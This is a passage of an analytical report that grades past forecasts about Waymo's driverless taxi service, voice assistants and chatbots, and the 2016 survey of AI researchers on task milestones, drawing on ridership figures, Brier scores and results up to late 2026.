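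National figures are less exact. Sacra, an investor-data site, puts Waymo at more than 500,000 trips a week in early November, or at least 71,000 a day, with about 4,000 vehicles. The true number may be higher, since InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Waymo had already announced 500,000 a week in March. Fleet size gives another estimate. The city-by-city figures in Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, add up to at least 3,800 cars, more than half of them in California. If the cars elsewhere were as busy as the Californian ones, the national total would be roughly 630,000 trips a week, or 90,000 a day. This is more likely to be too high than too low, because cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy.

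Waymo provides about 7–9% of the planned million trips a day, four years after the date that Jaguar Land Rover's timetable implied. Its rides for all of 2025, which Hong puts at 15 million, equal 15 days of trips under the plan.

Part of the shortfall comes from the size of the fleet. Waymo has about a fifth of the cars it planned, and not all of them are Jaguars. In March 2026, Digital Today counted 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's system as the Jaguars.

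The rest comes from how many trips each car makes. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock. A Waymo car makes about 18, based on Sacra's figures. In California between July and September 2026, the average ride was 4.25 miles and cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider, according to Hubbard. Fifty trips a day was never very plausible, because at those rates a car would have to cover more than 400 miles, averaging 17 miles an hour for 24 hours without stopping to charge. Shorter trips and less empty driving would help, but even with all 20,000 Jaguars, Waymo would probably have fallen well short of a million trips a day.

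Waymo's weekly rides doubled in the 11 months to March 2026. If they kept doubling about once a year, Waymo would reach the 2018 plan's million trips a day in around 2030, for a delay ratio of 3. Recent growth in California has been slower, with September only about 8% above April's weekly peak. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes a later forecast by Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, of a million trips a week by the end of 2026, a seventh of the rides in the 2018 plan. That forecast is not yet due, but Waymo would have to increase its weekly rides by more than half within weeks to meet it.

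### Why a demonstration was so far from a service

In October 2015 Google sent a blind passenger, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. By March 2018, according to Jaguar Land Rover, Waymo had a fleet on public roads with nobody in the front seat. Judged only on what the technology could do, predictions of a Level 4 car would have been right almost as soon as anyone made them, but the hard part was turning such a car into a service.

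A driverless service encounters rare situations far more often than a demonstration does. Suppose a car encounters something it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. A ten-mile demonstration would go smoothly 999 times out of 1,000, and people watching would conclude that the car worked. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At the same rate, its cars there would have encountered something they couldn't handle about 36 times a day.

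Some of these situations are hard to anticipate or practise. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could in principle treat each dead light as a four-way stop. But many sent requests for remote staff to confirm what was ahead, the requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. More ordinary situations can cause trouble too. Digital Today reported in March 2026 that two federal agencies were investigating Waymo, partly over cars that drove past stopped school buses.

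The company also has to prove that the cars are safe, which takes a huge number of miles because people are better drivers than crash reports suggest. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet had exactly the same death rate, r, the chance that it would cover m miles without a death would be

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rm}$$

That chance falls to 5%, a common standard of statistical evidence, when m is about 3/r, or 250 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could say with reasonable confidence that it was less deadly than human drivers. Google's 1.5 million test miles by 2016 were less than 1% of that distance, and Tesla's 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October 2026 are also far too few.

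Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence about safety sooner. Waymo reports that its cars reduce crashes causing serious injury or worse by 95%, based on data from the US cities where it operates. This is the company's own figure, and it depends on a fair comparison with people driving on similar roads. Nobody could have produced such a figure in 2018, because no driverless fleet had driven far enough. Companies needed many cars on the road to prove that the cars were safe, but regulators wanted evidence of safety before allowing that many. Companies could get around this by expanding in small steps, though Cruise's experience showed that one bad crash could badly set back a company that was still expanding.

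Each new city requires more preparation. Before opening in Germany, Waymo planned to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Browning's *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race* (2026) reports similar plans for Madrid, with manual driving to begin in autumn 2026 and driverless rides in 2027. Regulators also have to approve new service areas. California did not approve Waymo's expansion to 18 counties until August 2026, and Waymo said it would move into them gradually.

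A count of open cities makes Waymo's service look larger than it is, because some cities are not yet open to everyone and some have few cars. In Dallas, Waymo began in February 2026 with people from an interest list and admitted the general public in August, according to its *From the road* (2026). It had still not begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, the last step before taking passengers on them. San Diego and Tampa were among the 14 cities in September, but anyone without an invitation had to wait until 14 October, according to a later post in *From the road*. In Herger's figures, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had about two thirds of the cars, while Denver, San Diego and Tampa had only dozens each.

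A driverless service also needs staff on duty day and night to help any car that gets stuck, whereas a demonstration can have an engineer watching one vehicle. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Hubbard points out that this work grows with miles driven rather than rides given, so even empty cars need help.

Finally, a robotaxi company has to pay for its cars. Lyft's drivers bring their own, which is one reason Lyft could grow so quickly. The Jaguar started at $69,500 before Waymo added sensors or computers, according to Fortune. At that price, 20,000 cars would have cost about $1.4 billion, and the company would also have needed depots, chargers and cleaners. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hong reports that Waymo's division of Alphabet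 lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's, but robotaxis do not yet pay for their own expansion.

Of the forecasters in the table, only Ford made much allowance for these obstacles, by predicting cars that would drive only in set areas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, had publicly predicted a slow rollout.

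### Do cars with remote helpers count as driverless?

Critics argue that a car that calls for human help isn't driverless, and that the companies have only moved the driver to an office. This criticism intensified in 2023, when the press reported that Cruise's staff stepped in every two and a half to five miles. Waymo's rate in California works out to one stop for help every 206 miles, though the two companies may have counted different events.

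The SAE standard distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice but the car still drives itself. Waymo describes its system as remote assistance. If a car can't find a way past roadworks, for example, a worker may suggest a route, but the car's software determines whether the route is safe and does the driving.

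One way to test whether a car is driverless is to ask what happens if its remote worker doesn't respond. If the car would crash, the remote worker is its driver, but if it stops safely and waits, it is Level 4, because nobody has to be ready to take over. Waymo's cars passed this test during the San Francisco power cut, when help was slow to arrive and they stood still. But they were little use as taxis while stopped and they obstructed other traffic, so critics are right that the service depends on people, even if those people aren't driving.

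The small amount of remote work also suggests that Waymo's remote staff aren't driving the cars. Hubbard gives 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter, about four per 100 rides, or roughly 1,760 a day. Even if each took ten minutes, which seems generous, 12 people working at any one time could handle the average load for more than 2,000 cars. Waymo would need more remote staff for busy hours and emergencies, and many other workers to clean, charge and repair the cars, but a conventional taxi fleet of that size would need thousands of drivers.

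The grades in the table are the same whichever side of this argument is right. If only cars that never need human help counted as driverless, no company would be running a driverless taxi service even now, and every forecast would look worse.

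## Did voice assistants and chatbots develop as their makers expected?

People now commonly use ordinary language to communicate with computers, much as the large technology companies forecast in 2016. But they mostly type rather than speak, and the technology differs from the assistants those companies were selling. The product that made this way of using computers popular came from OpenAI, a laboratory less than four months old when Microsoft made the boldest of these forecasts.

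### What the companies said

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told software developers in a 2016 keynote that conversation could have "as profound an impact" as the graphical interface, the web and the touchscreen (*Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*, 2016). He said bots would be "like new applications" that a personal assistant would call on when a user needed them. On stage, a Microsoft manager asked the company's assistant, Cortana, to keep some dates free for a trip to Dublin. Cortana brought a hotel chain's bot into the Skype chat and gave it the dates, and the manager booked a room. Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) summarized the idea as "bots are the new apps" and reported that more than 30,000 developers were building bots with the company's tools.

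Nadella gave no date beyond "the years to come". Figures from the same keynote suggest that few people regularly talked to their computers yet. Windows 10 had more than 270 million users, and Cortana was answering a million spoken questions a day, or about one for every 270 users.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2016 that the world would move from "mobile first" to "AI first" and that the computer, whatever its shape, would in time become an assistant, but he gave no date. In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant in a convincingly human voice, and said it would start testing the system that summer.

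Facebook opened its Messenger app to bots in April 2016. The app had more than 900 million monthly users, according to *Messenger Platform at F8* (Marcus, 2016). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued that people should be able to message a business without phoning it or downloading an app (International Business Times, *Facebook's Zuckerberg Releases Messenger Platform With Bot Store And Live Video API*). A transcript from The Singju Post (2016) shows that he presented the day's plans as a ten-year roadmap, so they were targets rather than forecasts.

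Amazon said the least about the future. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, said in the company's 2017 results (Amazon, 2018) that projections for its assistant, Alexa, had been "very optimistic" and that Alexa had far exceeded them. Amazon didn't publish the projections, so outsiders can't check this. Bezos also told investors to expect the company to "double down".

### How the assistants worked

Assistants of this generation handled a request in stages. Speech recognition turned the sound into text. A classifier then sorted the text into one of a fixed list of "intents", such as playing music or setting a timer, and picked out the details it required, such as a singer's name. Code written for that intent looked up the answer or carried out the action, and the assistant read out a reply, often from a prewritten template. Text chatbots skipped the first stage but were otherwise similar. Vice's *Facebook's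 New Chatbot Is Unsure if Mark Zuckerberg Is a Murderer* quotes a Facebook researcher describing most of them as, in effect, "massive lookup databases".

This design suited short requests, because there are a limited number of ways to ask for a timer. In a conversation, though, the meaning of a sentence depends on what came before it. Rohit Prasad, who led Alexa's research, gave MIT Technology Review the example of someone who asks for the name of Adele's first album and then says "Play it". Alexa could do that, but if the person also asked what year the album came out and how many copies it sold before saying "Play it", earlier versions failed to identify what "it" meant. After Amazon trained the system on thousands of failed exchanges, it got this right "at least sometimes".

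Developers could always add more intents, and by early 2018 outside companies had built more than 30,000 Alexa "skills". But each skill handled only its own requests, and users had to remember its name. Adding skills let Alexa do more separate tasks but didn't make it better at moving between them. Nobody could write out the connections by hand, because even 100 intents allow 10,000 possible pairs of consecutive requests and 10 billion possible sequences of five.

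Mistakes also accumulate. If an assistant handles each exchange correctly with probability p, and the exchanges are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an error is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = p^n$$

A voice assistant that handles 95% of exchanges correctly will nearly always get a single command right, but it has less than a 5% chance of getting through a 20-minute conversation of 60 exchanges without an error. People get through conversations full of misunderstandings because they notice and correct them, but the voice assistants of the late 2010s were bad at that. If the speech recogniser got a request wrong, the assistant would usually answer the wrong question without signalling any uncertainty.

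The Alexa Prize shows how slowly the approach improved. To win the grand prize, a university team's bot had to hold a 20-minute conversation and earn a rating of 4 out of 5. Amazon Science gives the 2017 winner's rating as 3.17. The 2021 winner scored 3.28 and talked for 14 minutes 14 seconds, according to Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*, and no team had yet reached the goal. The winner's conversation time had risen by almost four minutes since 2017, but if ratings had kept improving at the same rate, they would have taken another 26 years to reach 4. The comparison is rough because the judges changed from year to year. Some teams had also begun to add early language models to their hand-written replies.

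### People behind the machine

Google trained Duplex for a few narrow kinds of phone call and said it could not hold a general conversation. Duplex became available on some of Google's own phones in late 2018, but in May 2019 Google said that call-centre workers were still making about a quarter of the calls.

Facebook's assistant M, announced in August 2015, attempted almost anything, including booking appointments and ordering flowers. Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot* explains that when the software couldn't work out what a user wanted, a worker took over and the user couldn't tell. The results were excellent, but every new user brought more work for the staff. Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, can look after a large fleet only because its cars seldom need them. M never grew beyond a test with about 2,000 people, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s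 license to kill M* (2018), when Messenger had at least 450,000 times as many users.

The version of M that Facebook released to the public in April 2017 only offered suggestions during chats between people. In CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), a reporter recalled that M responded to a discussion of a novel with bloodless corpses by suggesting dinner plans. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018.

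Microsoft withdrew Cortana's phone app in March 2021 and its Windows app in 2023. In May 2025 it closed Skype, which was supposed to host the company's bots.

Amazon sold tens of millions of its Alexa-powered Echo speakers in 2017 alone. It priced them low, hoping to earn money from what people did with them, but customers mostly used them to play music and set timers. According to press reports in 2024, Amazon's devices business, which also makes e-readers and TV sticks, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

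### Forecasts for voice search and voice shopping

For years, marketers repeated a forecast that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020, and usually credited it to the measurement company comScore. When the search marketer Brodie Clark asked comScore, the company replied that it had never published the forecast and named Andrew Ng, formerly of the Chinese search company Baidu, as the source.

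The claim goes back at least to 3 September 2014, when Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that voice and picture searches together would overtake text searches within five years, according to Gao (2014), in *Voice searches poised for huge growth, li says*. Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, repeated the forecast two weeks later and said that one in ten of Baidu's queries already came by speech, as reported in VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech and images* (2014). Later versions dropped picture searches, turned a Chinese company's remark about its own field into a worldwide statistic, and moved the deadline from 2019 to 2020.

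Search companies don't routinely publish how many queries are spoken, so Li's original forecast can't be graded. The popular version was almost certainly wrong. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* (2019) repeats an estimate that voice made up 13% of searches in 2019. That figure has no clear source and deserves little trust, but even three times that share would be well short of half. The same article cites a more encouraging survey, in which 48% of consumers said they used voice search. The survey counted people rather than searches, so someone who spoke one search and typed the next fifty would count as a voice user.

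The best-known shopping forecast came from the consultancy OC&C, whose *The talking shop* (2018) estimated that Americans would spend $40 billion a year through voice assistants by 2022, or 6% of all online spending. The British version, *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018), predicted a rise from £0.2 billion to £3.5 billion, which implies growth of about 77% a year for five years. The research was based on a survey of 1,500 smart-speaker owners, and 44% of British owners had reportedly bought something through their speaker in the past year.

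Six months later the technology site The Information reported that only 2% of people with an Alexa device had shopped with it, and that 90% of those had done so only once (summarised in The Next Web, 2018). The survey's figure covers a different group of people, but that can hardly explain why it is more than twenty times higher. Perhaps some respondents counted adding an item to a shopping list as a purchase.

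No official statistics record voice purchases, but the available estimates are low enough to show that OC&C's $40 billion forecast for 2022 was too high. Juniper Research's *Voice Assistant Transaction Values to Grow by Over 320% by 2023* put sales through voice assistants at $4.6 billion in 2021 and forecast $19.4 billion for 2023. Steady growth between those two figures would give about $9.4 billion in 2022, less than a quarter of OC&C's number. Americans also spent more online in 2022 than OC&C had assumed, about $1 trillion instead of $670 billion, so voice shopping's share of the market fell even further short of the forecast.

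The number of buyers also suggests that OC&C's $40 billion forecast was too high. eMarketer's *Purchases Via Smart Speakers Are Not Taking Off* projected that 21.6 million Americans would have bought something with a smart speaker by the end of 2020. Each of them would have had to spend about $1,850 a year by voice for sales to reach $40 billion, but OC&C itself found that people mainly used voice shopping for cheap items such as groceries.

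Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had been more cautious than the consultants. VentureBeat's *Voice search must identify user intent before it can make sales* quotes him as saying that voice was good for reordering household supplies but that most online shopping would need a display. A shopper can compare ten kettles on a screen in a few seconds, while listening to ten descriptions takes minutes.

### Assistants built on language models

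OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, and needs no list of intents. The model receives the whole conversation so far, so it gets "play it" along with the earlier mention of the album. It composes each reply from scratch, so nobody has to foresee the question. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and in 2026 more than a billion people were using AI.

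Amazon, Apple and Google already had assistants on hundreds of millions of phones and home devices, but they took years to rebuild them around language models. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) described these models as text-based, poorly suited to voice and unlikely to take the initiative in a conversation. They were also slow to reply, which is more awkward in speech than on a screen. Controlling devices was difficult too. A lamp needs exactly the right command, and the old assistants sent the same one every time, whereas a language model may word its output differently from one request to the next.

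In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around language models, and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later. Google said in March 2025 that its Gemini assistant would replace Google Assistant on phones, then extended the changeover into 2026. Apple promised a more capable Siri in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025, and announced in January 2026 that it would build the new version on Google's Gemini models. Microsoft replaced Cortana with Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models.

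### Grading the forecasts

Microsoft's 2016 post predicted that "intelligent conversations, such as those in Skype chat, will be where you discover information". People did come to discover information through intelligent conversations, but not in Skype chat.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation becomes a common way to use computers | 2016 | No date | More than a billion people use AI | Right on direction |
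| It does so "in the years to come" | 2016 | No date | ChatGPT appeared after six years and eight months | Not gradable |
| It happens in places like Skype | 2016 | No date | Microsoft closed Skype in 2025 | Wrong |
| Voice and picture searches overtake text | 2014 | 2019 | No published count | Not gradable |
| Americans spend $40 billion a year by voice | 2018 | 2022 | Probably less than a quarter of that | Wrong |
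| Most online shopping will need a display | By 2017 | No date | It still does | Right |
| A 20-minute socialbot will take "multiple years" | 2018 | No date | No team had managed it by 2021 | Right |

The timing of Microsoft's forecast can't be graded because "the years to come" has more than one reasonable reading. If it meant five years, ChatGPT's release gives a delay ratio of 1.3. If it meant ten, the ratio is 0.7 and Microsoft was too cautious. Either way, the forecast did much better on timing than those for driverless cars.

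The companies were least accurate about which device people would use. Phones and laptops remained the usual way to reach an assistant, and the smart speaker stayed a secondary product. This is also why Gartner's forecast about screenless browsing failed. None of the companies forecast who would lead, but each clearly expected its own platform to matter. If that counts as a prediction, Amazon and Facebook were wrong. Google recovered to become one of the leading developers, and Microsoft took part mainly by investing in OpenAI from 2019.

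### Credit for a forecast that another technology fulfils

Under the grading rules, a forecast is judged by its wording. Nadella predicted that people would use language to control computers, and he didn't specify intent classifiers as the method. Refusing him credit because the method changed would add a condition he never stated, and it would be unfair to forecasters who see strong demand and trust engineers to find a way to meet it.

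Microsoft and Facebook deserve only a little credit for their forecast, for two reasons. People had imagined talking computers for decades, in *Star Trek*, for example, so predicting that they would arrive at some point was neither new nor risky. In 2016 the two companies added the claim that they had arrived, but they based it on tools that weren't good enough. A developer who believed them and built a Skype bot that year would have wasted the effort.

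The reason a prediction came true also affects how much to trust the forecaster's next one. If it came true for the reasons the forecaster gave, that is evidence of good judgement about the technology, but if it came true because of a later invention, that is evidence only of good judgement about what people want. Nadella deserves the second kind of credit, because his keynote correctly described something that a great many people would use once it worked. His description of an assistant calling on other companies' services also looks prescient, since OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users book hotels through outside companies' apps inside the chat in October 2025. But he gave no sound reason to think that Cortana was close to doing this.

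## How well did AI researchers predict what machines would be able to do?

In May and June 2016, a team from Oxford, Yale and the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. The team contacted 1,634 people, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. These predictions are easier to score than most company forecasts because the respondents gave probabilities and the team fixed the list of tasks in advance.

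### What the survey asked

Survey respondents estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. These capability forecasts can be hard to grade, because if no lab tries a task, there may be no evidence either way.

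Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person saw only four tasks. Between 24 and 52 people judged each task, so some of the medians below may rest on as few as a dozen answers.

The survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the combined forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. Some respondents were instead asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave it a 50% chance within 122 years.

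Those two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job, yet respondents put full automation 77 years after HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports another inconsistency. Respondents asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two to get their rough estimate of 2061. A third of respondents also said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when HLMI would arrive.

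### The first scoring

Levermore (2023) scored the 32 narrow tasks in March 2023, using the forecasts from people who gave dates. Levermore judged that machines could do 10 of the tasks, while the forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.27 if the forecast times had all been 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if they had all been 1.5 times shorter. Another published version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives the experts 0.19, but recalculating from the grades in Levermore's table gives 0.21.

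Levermore concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job". They predicted the total number of successes well, but their score of 0.21 (lower is better) was only slightly better than the 0.215 that someone would have scored by knowing only that 10 of the 32 tasks would succeed and answering "31%" to every question. Levermore also shuffled the experts' forecasts among the tasks and got a worse score of 0.31. This suggests that the experts had some idea of which areas would move fastest, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single random shuffle.

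The scoring also used a crude rounding rule. Levermore set a cut-off 5.5 years after the survey and rounded each forecast down to the probability given for the last date before then. Respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing a good high-school history essay within two years and a 50% chance within seven. Levermore counted this as 10%, although a straight line between the two points gives 38% at the cut-off.

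Levermore thought the rule was unfair to the experts. It hurt them on tasks that machines had mastered, such as writing simple Python code, but helped them on tasks graded as failures, including the essay. Using straight lines throughout barely changes the overall score, to 0.22. The rule matters more for the comparison with earlier and later dates. For example, moving a 50% date from five years to six cuts the rounded forecast from 50% to 10%, which exaggerates the penalty.

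### The same tasks in December 2026

By mid-2026, the 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed. Adding up the probabilities gives about 18 expected successes from the researchers who gave dates and about 13 from those who gave the chance of success by set deadlines. These totals are lower than 28 because a task that has just reached its 50% date is as likely as not to be unfinished. Levermore left out the second group because none of its deadlines had arrived. The ten-year deadline has now passed, and that group's forecasts need no rounding.

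In the table below, "met" means a public result fits the task's wording. "Unclear" means machines do something close, but there is no good public test of the exact task. "Not shown" means there is no close result either. Levermore's ten successes are unchanged. The "not shown" grades are the least certain, because one obscure demonstration could overturn them.

| Task | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | March 2023 | December 2026 |
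|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 7 | 50% | Not met | Met |
| Translate a newly found language from one bilingual text | 20 | 20% | Not met | Unclear |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 10 | 30% | Not met | Unclear |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 | 65% | Met | Met |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 50% | Not met | Unclear |
| Handle telephone banking | 6 | 40% | Not met | Not shown |
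| Answer simple factual questions | 5 | 50% | Met | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | 50% | Met | Met |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 10 | 40% | Met | Met |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 25% | Not met | Met |
| Write a bestseller | 30 | 1% | Not met | Not shown |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | Not met | Unclear |
| Imitate a particular artist's songs | 10 | 60% | Not met | Unclear |
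| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 50% | Met | Met |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 8 | 25% | Not met | Unclear |
| Recreate a filmed scene from a new angle | 10 | 50% | Met | Met |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 50% | Met | Met |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | 50% | Met | Met |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | Not met | Met |
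| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 5% | Not met | Met |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 20% | Not met | Unclear |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Met | Met |
| Explain its moves in games | 10 | 30% | Met | Met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | Not met | Met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | 40% | Not met | Not shown |
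| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 8.5 | 10% | Not met | Not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from the screen image | 5 | 70% | Not met | Not shown |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | Not met | Not shown |
| Play any computer game like a novice after 10 minutes | 10 | 25% | Not met | Not shown |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 | 55% | Not met | Not shown |
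| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 10 | 30% | Not met | Met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | Not met | Not shown |

Machines have done 16 of the 32 tasks. The evidence is unclear for another seven, and machines have not been shown to do the remaining nine, so the true total is probably between 16 and 23. That is close to the 18 expected by people who gave dates and somewhat above the 13 expected by those who gave probabilities.

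The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks machines would be able to do. Those who gave probabilities assigned an average of 42% to the 16 tasks machines have since done and 43% to the nine they have not been shown to do. They rated seven tasks as more likely than not, and machines have clearly done only two of those. They gave four tasks a chance of 10% or less, and machines have done two of them. Without the unclear tasks, their Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Counting every unclear task as a failure would make the score 0.29, and counting every one as a success would make it 0.36.

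### Language, games and robots

Levermore found in 2023 that text and code had progressed faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics had progressed more slowly. That is still broadly true. Two weeks after Levermore's post, OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the US Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes essays. The Python task required only simple programs, such as one that sorts a list. By April 2026, the best models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

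It is still unclear whether AI can do several of the language tasks in the survey, because nobody has run the right tests. Google reported in 2024 that a Gemini model could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But those materials included a grammar book, whereas the survey allowed only one bilingual text. AI has done less well at telephone banking. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot.

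The poker forecast was almost exactly right. Survey respondents who gave dates saw a 50% chance of success by mid-2019, and in July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published a program that beat top professionals. For the other games, whether a forecast counts as correct often depends on its wording. The State of AI Report counted StarCraft as a success, but the survey required a machine to beat the best players at least half the time using only a video of the screen. DeepMind's program later ranked above 99.8% of human players, but it received information through a special interface and wasn't shown to beat the best players reliably.

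Graders also disagree about the Atari task. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark, but Levermore does not. The benchmark covers 57 games rather than every Atari game, but it is the standard one, so "met" seems the fairer grade.

Researchers gave mastery of Angry Birds a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, the highest on the list. A wealthy laboratory could quite possibly master the game within a year, which would make it feasible under the survey's definition, but the big laboratories have had little reason to try. The same may be true of StarCraft. Counting both as successes would improve the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.28, which is still worse than answering "50%" to every question.

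Companies have spent heavily on robotics, so lack of effort doesn't explain the failures there. Robots have folded laundry in public demonstrations since 2024, but generally more slowly than a person. The task had a 50% date of late 2021, so its delay ratio is at least 1.9. Robots did better at running. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, also faster than any person has run that distance on the road. The 50% date for running was mid-2026, so the robot was almost exactly on time.

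### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. The Putnam competition is a hard contest for North American undergraduates. People who gave dates put a 50% chance on a machine matching its best entrants within 35 years, or by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90. That result gives a delay ratio of about 0.27. The following month, a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems from the 2025 contest, though not all within the time that students get.

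Of the 32 tasks, proving publishable theorems had the latest 50% date, 2066. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, as Scott Aaronson describes in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). These results came a few months after the survey's tenth anniversary, but the survey's definition of a feasible task was one that a laboratory could do within a year, so proving publishable theorems was effectively feasible by mid-2026. The delay ratio is about 0.2.

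The survey's wording leaves some doubt about whether machines have done the task. It required them to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems themselves, whereas people posed these famous problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. A strict grader could call the outcome unclear, but the forecast would still look far too late, because inventing a new theorem to prove is usually easier than settling a question that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades.

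Researchers made the same mistake after they had seen modern language models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, months after the release of GPT-4. Respondents predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. Solving a long-standing problem took less than three years, a delay ratio of about 0.1.

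Researchers may have judged tasks partly by how hard people find them. Most adults can fold a shirt and very few can solve a Putnam problem, so researchers predicted that machines would fold shirts first. But a computer can check a proof, so a mathematical AI system can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. A robot has to practise with real cloth, or with a simulation that may not behave the same way.

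### Surveys and tournaments from 2018 and 2019

Researchers surveyed two or three years later had more evidence, and some of their forecasts improved. Zhang and colleagues ran their survey mostly in autumn 2019 and analysed forecasts from 296 researchers. For 13 of the 18 tasks carried over from 2016, the new respondents gave earlier dates, including 29.3 years earlier for the Putnam and 11.9 years earlier for publishable theorems. They did so even though the 2019 survey set a harder test. It asked when a laboratory would achieve each task and announce it, which also made the answers easier to grade.

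The new respondents were still too cautious about Atari. They gave a 50% chance of reaching that milestone by 2024, but DeepMind announced Agent57 about six months after they answered. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 respondents' answers with a different averaging method, the equivalent date was late 2033.

The 2016 respondents' forecasts implied that by the start of 2022 machines would succeed at about four of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues followed, but machines succeeded at two. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and once language models improved, machines succeeded at more of the tasks than the forecasts implied.

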